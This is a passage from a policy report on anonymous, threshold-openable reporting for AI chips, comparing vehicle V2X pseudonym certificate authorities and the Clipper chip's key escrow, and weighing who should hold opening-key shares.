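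When the misbehaviour authority has several reports naming different certificates, it has to find out whether the certificates belong to the same car. It asks the pseudonym certificate authority for the encrypted linkage inputs of two certificates and passes them to one of the linkage authorities, which can answer with just a yes or no.

If the answers confirm the suspicion, the misbehaviour authority asks the pseudonym certificate authority for the hash of the original certificate request. It sends the hash to the registration authority, which finds the matching enrolment certificate and puts it on an internal blacklist so that the car gets no new certificates. The registration authority returns only two encrypted references, without revealing the enrolment certificate. The linkage authorities use these references to look up the car's current seeds, which the misbehaviour authority then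 publishes on the revocation list.

No one learns who owns the car during revocation. The registration authority knows which enrolment certificate it has blocked, but the certificate contains no real-world identifier. To find the owner, someone would have to obtain the certificate and trace the equipment, presumably through the manufacturer and then the vehicle register. The revocation procedure doesn't include this step. An owner who lost access by mistake would need to have the equipment wiped and enrolled again, because the system can't undo a revocation.

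The vehicle procedure links a vehicle's messages without naming the vehicle, whereas opening a chip's report names the chip without linking its other reports. A licensing agency that only wanted to disable diverted chips could copy the vehicle procedure. To find the reseller, it would need the registration authority to hand over the enrolment certificate under the applicable legal standard.

### When authorities collude or lie

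Brecht and colleagues list the combinations of authorities that one organisation must not run. The registration authority and the pseudonym certificate authority together would know which certificates each car received. The pseudonym certificate authority and either linkage authority could link all of a car's certificates, and so could the two linkage authorities. The misbehaviour authority must be separate from all of these, or it could get around the limits on its investigations.

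A single dishonest authority may still be able to link a car's certificates, however. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2017) studied an earlier version of the design in *Protecting Vehicular Networks Privacy in the Presence of a Single Adversarial Authority* and found that the misbehaviour authority could learn a lot about innocent cars just by doing its job. Suppose the system revokes a car once three different cars have accused it. To count the accusers correctly, the misbehaviour authority has to know which of the accusers' certificates belong to the same car, and likewise for the accused. It could request this information without supervision.

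A malicious misbehaviour authority could go further by inventing accusations. If a car has one genuine accusation against it, the authority could invent two more to reach the threshold and obtain the car's seeds, and it could do this as often as it liked.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose moving the counting to the linkage authority. It would return a table listing each car under a random label, with the number of accusations against it plus random noise. The noise follows differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics under which adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any result. However, at one common setting ($\varepsilon = 1$), the noise would make a car with two accusations appear to have at least three about 18 per cent of the time. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, misbehaving cars still lost their certificates as intended.

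The 2018 design's yes-or-no answers are only a partial fix, because a determined misbehaviour authority could still ask about every pair of reported certificates. For 1,000 certificates, that means 499,500 questions. Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend that the other authorities demand signed authorisation for each request, limit how many they answer and keep logs for regular audits. They also say that what the linkage authorities should be allowed to disclose is an open research question.

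### The European version

*Comparison of Credential Management Systems Based on the Standards of IEEE, ETSI* (Chen, 2026) explains that Europe divides the work between two bodies. An enrolment authority knows the vehicle's long-term identity, and an authorisation authority issues the pseudonym certificates. A vehicle's request for certificates includes a signature made with its long-term key. The authorisation authority forwards this signature to the enrolment authority, which confirms that the vehicle is entitled to certificates. The European system has no separate registration authority. China's standard is closer to the American design.

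When the power to link is split between only two bodies, only one pair can collude, but together they hold all of that power. Brorsson, Stankovski and Hell (2019), in *Guarding the Guards*, consider the promise not to collude a weak safeguard in both the European and American systems, because the public could not tell if the authorities broke it.

A European research proposal, *CoPRA* (Bißmeyer, Petit and Bayarou, 2013), adds a data protection agency, a misbehaviour evaluation authority and a law enforcement agency. According to Brorsson and colleagues, it can also restrict an investigation to linking certificates without naming the vehicle. Tracing tokens also separate linking from naming for chips.

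### What is running in 2025 and 2026

The American government ran a trial version, which it expected to last until December 2020. By 2024, several companies were selling certificates for real deployments, according to the ITS Joint Program Office's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024). But the rules meant to keep the authorities separate are unfinished. The United States and Canada have no common certificate policy, and the few policies that providers have written for themselves are incomplete, according to *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report by the industry association 5GAA. 5GAA's model policy still includes linkage and misbehaviour authorities.

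Operational deployments in Europe are also limited, though Austria and Germany are ahead. Wille, Skytterholm and Meland (2025), in *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, add that the security standards were not finalized until 2024 and that road authorities can't find enough specialists, so many will probably outsource the work. If two authorities hired the same contractor, the separation between them would be mostly formal.

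Misbehaviour detection is less mature than the certificates. Some false messages are easy to catch, such as those reporting a position hundreds of miles from the receiver or a speed of 150 miles per hour, both examples from the University of Virginia's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Overview*. Subtler cases are harder, partly because of the pseudonyms. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) points out that when only the authorities can link pseudonyms, a car cannot check on its own whether two suspicious messages have the same sender.

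Revocation is also slow to take effect. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes how a car can drive past an expelled car before receiving the new revocation list. During that gap, an attacker who invents phantom cars with believable paths could escape detection altogether. The paper concludes that closing the gap probably requires changes to the credential system, such as shorter certificate lifetimes.

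### Replacing the cars with chips

Cars need revocation lists because they are often offline. Brecht and colleagues note that the lists would be unnecessary if devices had to request new certificates frequently, since the system could refuse those requests. AI chips in data centres are nearly always connected, so an issuer could hand out certificates a day at a time and would then need the linkage authorities only for tracing.

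The number of certificates is also manageable. A chip that reports every hour makes 168 reports a week, so with 20 certificates it would use each one about eight times, and anyone could link the reports that share a certificate. Giving every report its own certificate would take 876 million certificates a year for the example fleet of 100,000 chips, about 0.3 per cent of what the vehicle system is meant to handle.

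Hash chains would also be useful for stolen chips. The seeds for the week of the theft would leave the lawful owner's reports from earlier weeks unlinked, whereas a published tracing token would not. But investigators couldn't choose an end date, so if the owner recovered the chip, its reports would stay linkable until it received new certificates.

Hiding among other devices is harder for chips than for vehicles. The vehicle system relies on a large, moving crowd, and pseudonyms fail when the crowd is small or moves predictably. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) gives two examples. If only one of three cars on a road changes its pseudonym, an observer can easily match the new pseudonym to the old one. If all three change at once, the observer can still match old and new pseudonyms by predicting where each car will be next.

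Chips stay in place, so their next position is easy to predict. If a country has only one data centre, every report from that country must come from its operator's chips, whatever certificates they use. Shuffling also fails if an operator installs 500 chips on a day when nobody else installs any, because the pseudonym certificate authority will know that all of that day's requests came from the same place. Group signatures avoid the shuffling problem because a chip doesn't need a new certificate for each report, but they don't hide a country's only data centre.

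Chip owners are also more powerful than drivers. A cloud company could buy the firm that runs a linkage authority, or be its largest customer. It could also file accusations from thousands of its own chips, each under a valid pseudonym, so the number of accusers would be a poor test of whether a chip had misbehaved. Cars can at least check each other's positions by radio, but a chip has no comparable way to check a chip in another building.

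Mistakes and attacks would also do more harm in a system for AI chips. The vehicle system's risk assessment assumed that messages only warn drivers and never control the car. Under that assumption, even an attacker who wrongly revoked the certificates of huge numbers of cars would leave the roads no more dangerous than before the system existed. If AI chips needed valid certificates to operate, the same attack could shut down data centres.

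A government is the hardest adversary for this design, because it can order several organisations to hand over their records at once. To keep any one government from controlling a forbidden combination, designers would have to put the pseudonym certificate authority and the two linkage authorities in three separate countries, and the misbehaviour authority in a fourth. The registration authority could share a country with one of the linkage authorities. None of the four countries could be willing to help another, whereas splitting a key between two blocs requires only that those two distrust each other.

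### Divided records compared with a divided key

A 5-of-7 opening key requires five shares whether the openers are honest or corrupt. When records are divided among five authorities instead, an honest revocation needs all five, but two can be enough for abuse.

Suppose each authority, like each opener in the earlier table, independently has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt and a 0.9 chance of being available. Even if the misbehaviour authority is always honest, the chance that the other four include a dangerous pair is about 0.036, roughly 200 times the chance of a corrupt quorum under 5-of-7. The chance that all five authorities are available is only 0.59, compared with 0.974 for at least five of seven openers. The gap in availability would be smaller in practice, because a well-run certificate service would be online far more than 90 per cent of the time. Better servers wouldn't change the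 gap in corruption risk, which depends on the structure of the system.

Adding more linkage authorities would not help much. If there were five, all of them would have to collude to compute the linkage values by themselves. But the pseudonym certificate authority sees each one's contribution before combining them, so it could still link a car's certificates with the help of just one. *Privacy-preserving certificate linkage/revocation in VANETs without Linkage Authorities* (Simplicio, Cominetti and colleagues, 2018) proposes removing the linkage authorities.

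Stolen records also stay useful. A thief who copies the registration authority's database this year and the pseudonym certificate authority's next year can match every request that appears in both. Openers, by contrast, can refresh their shares, which makes stolen ones useless.

The vehicle procedure also gives an accused owner less protection than threshold opening does. When openers name a chip, they prove that they decrypted the report correctly, whereas the vehicle procedure includes no proof that an outsider could check. The pseudonym certificate authority could copy the linkage value from someone's certificate into a new one, attach a key of its own and sign a false message, and an investigation would then lead to the innocent owner. If chips used the same procedure, the authority could frame a particular company by copying the linkage value from a certificate from a country where that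 company has the only data centre.

Divided records work with the ordinary signatures that chips can already produce, and they let the authorities answer narrow questions, such as whether two reports came from the same chip, without naming anyone. An opening key can only reveal an identity, unless designers add further cryptography. A regulator that wanted a system within a year or two might therefore choose divided records, accept the weaker protection and plan to replace them later.

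Brorsson and colleagues propose that each vehicle pseudonym should come with the car's encrypted identity. The car would split the decryption key among the cars around it and the authorities, whose share would always be required. To collect the other shares, the authorities would have to post a public request, and honest cars would answer only publicly posted requests. Brorsson and colleagues concede that a group of colluding cars could give shares only to each other and then refuse to hand them to the authorities. This would be the normal situation among chips, because a chip's neighbours nearly always belong to the same operator.

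## The Clipper chip and what key escrow taught

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to encrypt telephone calls strongly but let investigators with a wiretap order decrypt them. Each chip's key would be divided between two agencies. Officials called the method key escrow because third parties would hold the keys and release them only under set conditions. The government abandoned the chip within a few years, and opponents of AI chip tracking now cite it as a warning.

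### How the chip gave officials access

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly planned an alternative, the Clipper chip, that would let investigators decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the devices. Strong encryption counted as a munition and was very hard to export. The government gave other manufacturers an incentive to use Clipper by offering to let them export products that contained it.

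Each chip had a permanent device key, and each call had its own session key, which encrypted the conversation. Before two chips could exchange encrypted speech, each had to send the other an access field. The field contained the sending chip's serial number, the session key encrypted under that chip's device key, and a short checksum for detecting a false field. The chip encrypted the whole field under a "family key" shared by all compatible devices.

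The device key was the exclusive-or of two 80-bit components, so neither component alone revealed anything about it. In February 1994, the Department of Justice (1994) announced that the escrow agents holding them would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury.

This was a 2-of-2 threshold scheme without threshold decryption. The agents handed over the key components themselves, and the investigators' equipment rebuilt the whole device key from them.

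### From a wiretap order to a decrypted call

The White House (1994) explained the procedure using the example of drug smugglers with encrypted phones. Investigators would take these steps:

1. They obtain legal authorization for the wiretap, normally a court order, and start recording.
2. They find that the calls are encrypted, decrypt the access field with the family key and read the chip's serial number.
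3. They send both escrow agents a certification that identifies the investigating agency, the source of the authorization, its expiry date, the chip and the machine that will decrypt the calls.
4. Each agent releases its component for that chip.
5. The machine combines the components, recovers the session key for each call and decrypts the conversation.
6. When the authorization ends, the machine must lose its ability to decrypt that chip's calls, and the investigators may not keep the components.

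The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) required investigators to send the escrow agents a certification to obtain key components. The certification had to give a docket number or similar reference, but investigators did not have to send the court order or the evidence behind it, so the agents had no good way to recognise a false certification. Once the certification arrived, the agents had to release the components. In federal criminal cases, the investigating agency could write the certification itself, and a government attorney would confirm it as soon as practicable, possibly after the release.

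The device key also gave access to more than the warrant covered, because it could decrypt every call ever made with that chip. One industry organisation raised this objection when the government asked for comments. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the standard did not cover administrative limits on using the key, and that future chips could include technical limits.

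### Why Clipper failed

Some of the problems were in the design. The encryption algorithm, Skipjack, was classified because, NIST explained, anyone could use a public algorithm to build a device without the escrow feature. A few outside experts reviewed Skipjack and supported the proposal in July 1993, according to a timeline by EPIC, an American privacy group, but other cryptographers could not repeat their work. The algorithm might not have stayed secret anyway, since NIST estimated that the chip would resist attack for one to four years if a specialised laboratory had $1 million to $4 million to spend. In 1994, Blaze found that the chip's short checksum could not guarantee a usable access field.

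NIST also conceded that the chip did not enforce two-party control. The factory could program each chip only once, so both components had to go in during the same session. One commenter warned that the second agent could then read the first agent's component. The government relied on administrative rules to prevent this.

Splitting the key between two escrow agents would not have protected it against a single improper order from the president to both, because both agents belonged to the executive branch. So did the federal investigators whose requests they handled. Several commenters told NIST that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that this was a policy question, separate from the technical standard.

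People whose keys the agents released improperly also had little recourse. The Department of Justice wrote that its procedures created no substantive rights, and that breaking them would not be grounds for excluding lawfully acquired wiretap evidence. The ordinary wiretap laws still applied, but defendants could not invoke any penalty for violations of the escrow rules. The department promised to check every federal case itself, but said only that it "may" make inquiries in state and local cases.

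Even a sound chip run by trusted institutions would have had trouble finding buyers. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the Clipper chip, and each device cost more than $1,000, while software could increasingly encrypt communications at almost no extra cost. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a secret American algorithm whose keys the American government held, and some commenters warned that other countries would not accept it. Because the system was voluntary, criminals could use something else. NIST answered that the government wanted to make escrowed encryption widespread and affordable.

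Nearly all of the 298 comments from companies and individuals opposed the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of them, so they are better evidence of organised opposition than of public opinion. The government adopted the standard anyway. Until 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration promoted encryption stronger than 56 bits only if it came with "key recovery", a broader version of key escrow, and used export controls to push companies towards it. By the end of the decade, the government had given up and relaxed the export rules. NIST formally withdrew the Clipper standard in October 2015, according to its page for the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994).

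Blaze thinks escrow would probably have failed even with a stronger mechanism, because of its cost and the danger of keeping a growing database of keys. The evidence about cost is better than the evidence about the danger, because Clipper was never used widely enough to test whether two agencies could guard millions of keys for decades.

### The reports of 1997 and 2015

Eleven cryptographers and security researchers examined key recovery in general in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They started from governments' demand for fast, secret access to nearly all encrypted communications and stored data, and argued that any system meeting it creates a new path to the data that the user cannot control or even see. Insiders can abuse that path, and the stored keys attract thieves. Such a system also ends forward secrecy,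 the practice of destroying each session's key so that nobody can decrypt old conversations later.

These problems would be worse at scale. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys, and American regulations gave key holders two hours to respond, day or night. Abelson and colleagues expected key holders working at that speed would sometimes accept forged requests or release the wrong key.

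They also argued that no way of splitting the keys removes these problems. Splitting a key can reduce the risk of theft, but splitting it in half at least doubles the key holders' costs, and the reassembled key becomes another target. They saw no legitimate reason to recover keys used for signatures, because the owner can replace a lost key, while a stolen copy lets someone impersonate the owner.

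Supporters of lawful access replied that escrow gave the government no new right to listen. The Department of Justice argued that the rules for authorizing wiretaps would stay the same, and that Clipper struck "an excellent balance" between privacy and the protection of society. Without escrow, investigators could get a judge's approval for a wiretap and still record only noise. Abelson and colleagues deliberately limited their 1997 report to technical risks and costs, so it does not refute this argument. They did not estimate how many crimes investigators would solve with the keys.

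Blaze offers some evidence on that point. According to American wiretap reports, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases in 2010, and it did not keep them from the evidence in any of the six. He suggests that investigators had learned to get data from the computers at either end of a conversation. Supporters of access could fairly answer that these figures are old and cover only wiretaps, not locked phones or stored files. Investigators may also not request a wiretap when they expect encryption.

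When officials renewed their demands, all eleven researchers joined four colleagues to write *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They pointed out that the loss of access predicted in the 1990s had not happened, and that law enforcement had found ways to get far more data than before. They argued that compulsory access would now do even more damage, because it would undo forward secrecy and introduce hidden flaws into a much more complicated internet. It would also raise the question of which governments could use the access and under whose laws. They wanted policymakers to demand a concrete technical proposal and answers to a detailed list of questions before taking such a system seriously (excerpt in Statewatch, *Keys Under Doormats*).

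Threshold opening meets part of that demand, since cryptographers have published complete schemes with security proofs. For AI chips, nobody has yet supplied the rest, such as the names of the key holders and the rules they would follow.

### Clipper in the argument over AI chips

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, used Clipper as its main historical example against building controls into GPUs. It argued that backdoors and kill switches create single points of failure, and that Clipper's government access had undermined users' confidence. It distinguished these hardware controls from optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. That distinction became harder to maintain when Nvidia decided to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, though the software is still not a hardware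 backdoor.

TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether tracking features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied that they could. The article also says analysts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy H200 chips, even though President Trump had said he would permit the exports.

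Supporters of location verification reject the comparison with Clipper. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who says that timing a chip's replies would reveal nothing about its computations and would not show its exact position. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for the bill, adds that location checks, unlike Clipper, could come in a software update and could not read data, and that companies would run them openly and notify the government only if they found evidence of diversion or tampering.

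The point about reading data is the strongest of these. The promise that companies would keep the location data is weaker, because PolicyRisk's summary of the House bill describes an inventory of chips and end users held by the Commerce Department. The Action Fund also claims that the bill forbids backdoors, but the clause it quotes does not mention them. The clause means only that nobody may interpret the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches, and it does not ban those mechanisms.

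Part of the disagreement is about the word "backdoor." The Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access. Clipper did not have one by that definition, since the government announced the access field and published the procedure for using it. People called it a backdoor because someone other than the user could gain access and the user could not prevent it. In that broader sense, an opening key is a backdoor too, though it reveals only the chip's identity, not the customer's data.

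### Content and identity

The objection that official access gives thieves a new way in still applies to opening keys, but a theft would expose less than the theft of a Clipper device key, which would have exposed private conversations. A stolen opening key would reveal which chip sent each report, and therefore the size and movements of companies' fleets, but not their models or their customers' data.

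Clipper protected identities much less than it protected conversations. Anyone with the family key could read the serial number in an access field without asking either escrow agent. An agency that collected access fields could presumably have learned which devices were in use and when. In the AI chip example, the threshold protects the identity itself, so investigators cannot learn the serial number until five openers agree.

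The starting point also differs, because Clipper replaced a product that would have given the government no access. Today's AI chip reports already identify the chip to the verifier, so encrypting that identity and dividing the key would give operators more privacy than they have now. However, the 1997 criticism holds if the alternative is reports that nobody can open, and adding an opener then makes the system less secure.

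The warning about signature keys also applies to AI chips. Openers need only a decryption key, and nobody should store copies of the chips' signing keys, because those copies would make framing possible.

### Secret and published designs

NIST had to keep Skipjack secret because the escrow feature depended on controlling who could build compatible devices. A group signature algorithm can be public because the verifier rejects any report without a valid proof that it contains a member's encrypted identity. Anyone can repeat this check. Clipper relied on a checksum for the same purpose, but the checksum was too weak.

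Publishing the algorithm would not fully answer the objection to secrecy, because publication does not show that a particular chip runs the algorithm faithfully. Independent inspection of the hardware and firmware would matter just as much. A successful break would do less damage than with Clipper, since extracting one AI chip's signing key should compromise only that chip. Reverse engineering one Clipper chip could have revealed the algorithm used in all of them.

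### Two agents and a larger quorum

Seven openers with a threshold of five improve on two escrow agents in three ways. The scheme survives the loss of two shares, whereas Clipper could not have recovered a chip's key if either agent had lost its component. The openers never need to reassemble the key, which removes one of the targets for attackers that the 1997 report described. They also open one report at a time, while a single release by Clipper's agents unlocked a chip's whole history.

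The demands on key holders could be much lighter as well. The AI chip figures below are for the example fleet, and its rules are assumptions:

| | Key recovery as governments wanted it in 1997 | Opening AI chip reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who could ask | More than 17,000 American agencies, and others abroad | A few licensing or enforcement bodies |
| Time to respond | Two hours, day or night | Several days in most cases |
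| What it covered | Hundreds of billions of session keys | 876 million reports a year |
| Notice to the owner | None | Possible once secrecy is no longer needed |

Longer deadlines would give openers time to examine the signed report, something Clipper's agents never had. Notifying owners would restore the vigilance of the key's owner, which the 1997 report called the first line of defence. But a government could reverse both choices. If it demanded openings within two hours and without notice, most of the old criticism would apply again, even if the cryptography were perfect.

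Clipper's main institutional fault was that both escrow agents answered to one government. A larger quorum would not fix this if five of the seven openers also answered to one government. Adding openers would not give operators a legal remedy either. The AI chip scheme's rules would have to create one and require a record of each opening.

### Individuals and companies

Most of the privacy argument against Clipper concerned people's conversations with each other. AI chip operators are companies, and many already accept licences and audits as a condition of buying controlled equipment. Requiring them to report a chip's location interferes much less with personal freedom than requiring every phone call to be available for wiretapping.

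Governments may be tempted to misuse company secrets, however. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that national agencies might abuse key recovery to help their own country's corporations. This was a minor concern for a system that mostly carried private phone calls. It matters more for AI chips because every report concerns a company's equipment, and the government requesting an opening may favor a domestic competitor of the company it wants to identify.

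Data centre operators also have fewer alternatives than Clipper's potential users had. People who disliked Clipper could encrypt their calls with other products, but operators can't replace advanced GPUs with free software. A reporting requirement could therefore succeed where a voluntary encryption chip failed, especially if chips had to report in order to work.

Of the reasons Clipper failed, weak foreign demand is the most likely to recur. AI Frontiers reports concerns that restrictions on American suppliers could benefit the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, but it also suggests that credible location checks could allow sales to more countries. The Action Fund makes a similar case for exports to trusted partners. A published algorithm would only partly reassure a host country that fears American surveillance if Washington still controlled enough shares to open reports by itself.

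## Who should hold the opening keys

Clipper's two escrow agents answered to the same government. Choosing key holders for AI chip reports is harder because the chips, the companies that run them and the government that wants to track them are often in different countries. A threshold protects operators only if the key holders have different interests and answer to different authorities.

### What to look for in a key holder

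An opener should be independent of both the agency that suspects a violation and the operator or owner of the suspect chip. Openers should also be hard to compel as a group. Each has to obey the law where it works, and a government might order it to use its share or forbid it from doing so. The group can resist this pressure if no single court or ministry has authority over a quorum.

Openers must also be able to guard a key share for years, check signed reports with their own software, and respond when a case comes up. The operators and host states whose secrets are at stake have to accept the openers too. An exporting state could impose an unpopular opener on buyers who have no other source of chips, but those buyers would probably cooperate as little as they could.

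The ratings below are rough judgements, with the United States as the exporting state.

| Candidate | Independence | Resistance to American orders | Competence | Availability | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Exporting state's agency | Weak | Weak | Medium | Strong | Weak |
| Host state | Medium | Strong | Varies | Varies | Medium |
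| American court | Strong | Medium | Weak | Medium | Medium |
| Operators | Weak | Varies | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| Independent auditor | Medium | Varies | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| International body | Strong | Strong | Unknown | Unknown | Strong |

### What each candidate gains from opening or refusing

Nvidia has the skills to hold an opening key and already receives data from Fleet Intelligence, but it could profit from opening anonymous reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) says that monitoring can help chip companies divide their market. Some customers have linked gaming GPUs together for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms, and a manufacturer that detected this could push them towards more expensive chips.

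A manufacturer that held an opening key could refuse to open a report to protect a large customer or hide a failure in its own export checks. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called his dealings with the Singapore-based company Megaspeed "completely normal" while American and Singaporean authorities were investigating it over suspected chip diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had counted all of its GPUs there. He may be right, but a supplier that has publicly vouched for a customer is a poor choice to decide whether to open that customer's reports. Nvidia is appointing a chief compliance officer, but that officer will report to Huang, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

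The manufacturer would have influence even without a share of the opening key. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add location checks through a firmware update. If the manufacturer also wrote the firmware for anonymous reports, it would control the code that encrypts each chip's identity. This is a reason to give the shares to others and consult the manufacturer only as a technical expert.

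Openings would give the exporting state's agency evidence of smuggling and possibly a view of foreign companies' chip fleets. The agency might refuse to open a report if the result could show that it had licensed a sale to a smuggler. In the United States, the Commerce Department can allow or block advanced chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On 17 November 2026, the department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If it also held a share of the opening key, it would choose the forbidden locations, allege that a chip was in one and help de-anonymize that chip. The agency is the natural body to request openings, so it should not also hold a share.

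Host states have mixed motives too. A government may want to catch smugglers so that the country doesn't lose its supply of chips, and it may be curious about the foreign companies in its territory. It may also want to protect data-centre investment, a favoured local company or its own security services. A host state is useful as an opener mainly because the exporting state can't simply order it to cooperate.

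Judges have less to gain from opening a signature or refusing to, though they may defer to the government when it cites national security. Few judges could check a group signature themselves, but a technical office could hold a share of the opening key on the court's behalf. If every opening required that share, the other keyholders could not identify a chip without the court's consent.

Operators would be vigilant key holders because improper openings would hurt them most. But they might want to identify a rival's chips, and they share an interest in refusing requests that could embarrass the industry. Under a 5-of-7 threshold, an operators' association with one share could not block an opening and might not even hear about it, because the other six holders could proceed without it. If its share were required for every opening, the association would hear about each one but could also veto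 it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for chip licences that lets one country monitor approvals without being able to block them. The monitored country's own chips would approve the licences, and the other country would watch all communication with those chips. Operators could watch the openers' decryption equipment in a similar way, but this would work only if nobody had copied the key shares to other machines.

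Independent auditors could be competent and quick, but their interests depend on who pays them. An auditor paid by operators could refuse requests to open in order to keep its clients, while one paid by the agency could agree to them to keep its contract. Funding auditors through a levy on all operators and appointing them for fixed terms would weaken both incentives. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that auditors could receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. Holding a share in an opening key would give them much more power than receiving those reports.

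Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A treaty could give such a body immunity from national courts, which would make it the hardest candidate to compel. But it might open reports too readily to prove its usefulness, or refuse to open them to keep a powerful member from leaving. The agency doesn't exist yet, and Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades.

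### Multi-party control in AI governance proposals

Researchers have proposed dividing control of AI chips among several parties, but mostly to approve computations or enforce rules. Belfield describes chips that would start a very large training run only after every party had cryptographically approved it, which he calls "akin to distributing a veto". According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024 that chips should need operating licences approved by all or most of a defined set of governments. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes a secure processor alongside each AI chip to enforce rules that several governments or other parties could set together. Baker and colleagues mention multi-party approval as a safeguard against misuse of enforcement powers.

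None of this is close to deployment. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and put multi-party control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. Open questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what to do when one doesn't respond. The cryptography for opening reports is more mature, since election systems already use threshold decryption, but a chip scheme would face the same institutional questions.

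The proposals also concern approving training runs, which differs from identifying chips. An operator would know whether its training run had approval, because the chips could not start the run without it. Openers can identify a chip without the operator ever finding out. A government that withholds a licence by mistake can issue it later, but nobody can make a revealed identity secret again. The flexHEG memo claims that its approach would remove the need for a central chip registry, but openers would still need one to find a chip's owner.

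*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes closest to proposing anonymous reporting. A chip could time signals to a trusted server without identifying itself to that server, then certify only that it was in a permitted area. The description includes no way for an authority to identify the chip later.

### Three arrangements for the example fleet

An opening requires five of the example fleet's seven shares, so the holders of any three can block it. The table compares three hypothetical arrangements: two ways of distributing the seven shares, and a two-bloc agreement between the United States and China.

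| Arrangement | Who holds the shares | Who can open alone | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls run by one state | Six American bodies and one host-state body; any five can open | The American bodies | Any three holders, so at least two must be American |
| Allied scheme | Two for the United States; one each for Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and a group of host states; any five can open | No single government | The United States with any one other holder, or any three of the others |
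| US-China agreement | Five for each side; opening needs three from each | Neither side | Either side |

Suppose the American holders in the first arrangement are the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, the customs service, a court's technical office, an auditor and Nvidia. The three executive agencies would need only two more shares, which Nvidia and the auditor might provide willingly or under a legal order. Neither the court nor the host state could then stop them.

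Counting on Nvidia to check the government would be risky because the two sometimes want the same thing. Eastland reports that in 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful lobbying against an earlier chip bill. Requiring the court's share for every opening would be an improvement, but foreign operators would still depend on one country's judges.

The allied scheme spreads the shares among the governments that control the chip supply. Belfield points out that the dominant companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement to control the supply needs only a small group. If a report placed a chip in a forbidden country, the United States could open it only with three other holders. The other five holders could open it without the United States only if they all agreed.

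Giving allies shares of the opening keys protects operators only if those allies can refuse a request to de-anonymize a chip. The Standard reports that the proposed Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China. A government that is negotiating with the United States over its largest equipment maker may not want to start a second dispute by refusing to open a single chip's identity.

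Host states would have even less influence, since their one share can't block an opening without two more. Belfield expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their access to chips, and an opening scheme run mainly by suppliers might cause similar resentment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that smaller states could act together as one approver with a veto over decisions about chip rules. Giving host states a similar veto in the allied scheme would mean requiring their share for every opening.

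The same work predicts that major states would not accept a voting system in which the others could outvote them. A US-China agreement would therefore probably have to give each side a veto. Suppose the two governments promise to keep registered chips in declared data centres, and a report then places a chip in a country where neither has declared one. Each government could ask its own operators whether they sent the report. If one of them did, that government's openers would have a reason to refuse to open it.

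But a refusal could give information away too. If China's openers had agreed to 19 requests and then refused the twentieth, American officials would suspect that the chip was Chinese, though they wouldn't know which chip it was. Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as presumed evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a violation itself. To avoid giving itself away, a government would also have to refuse some harmless requests, which would make the agreement less useful to both sides.

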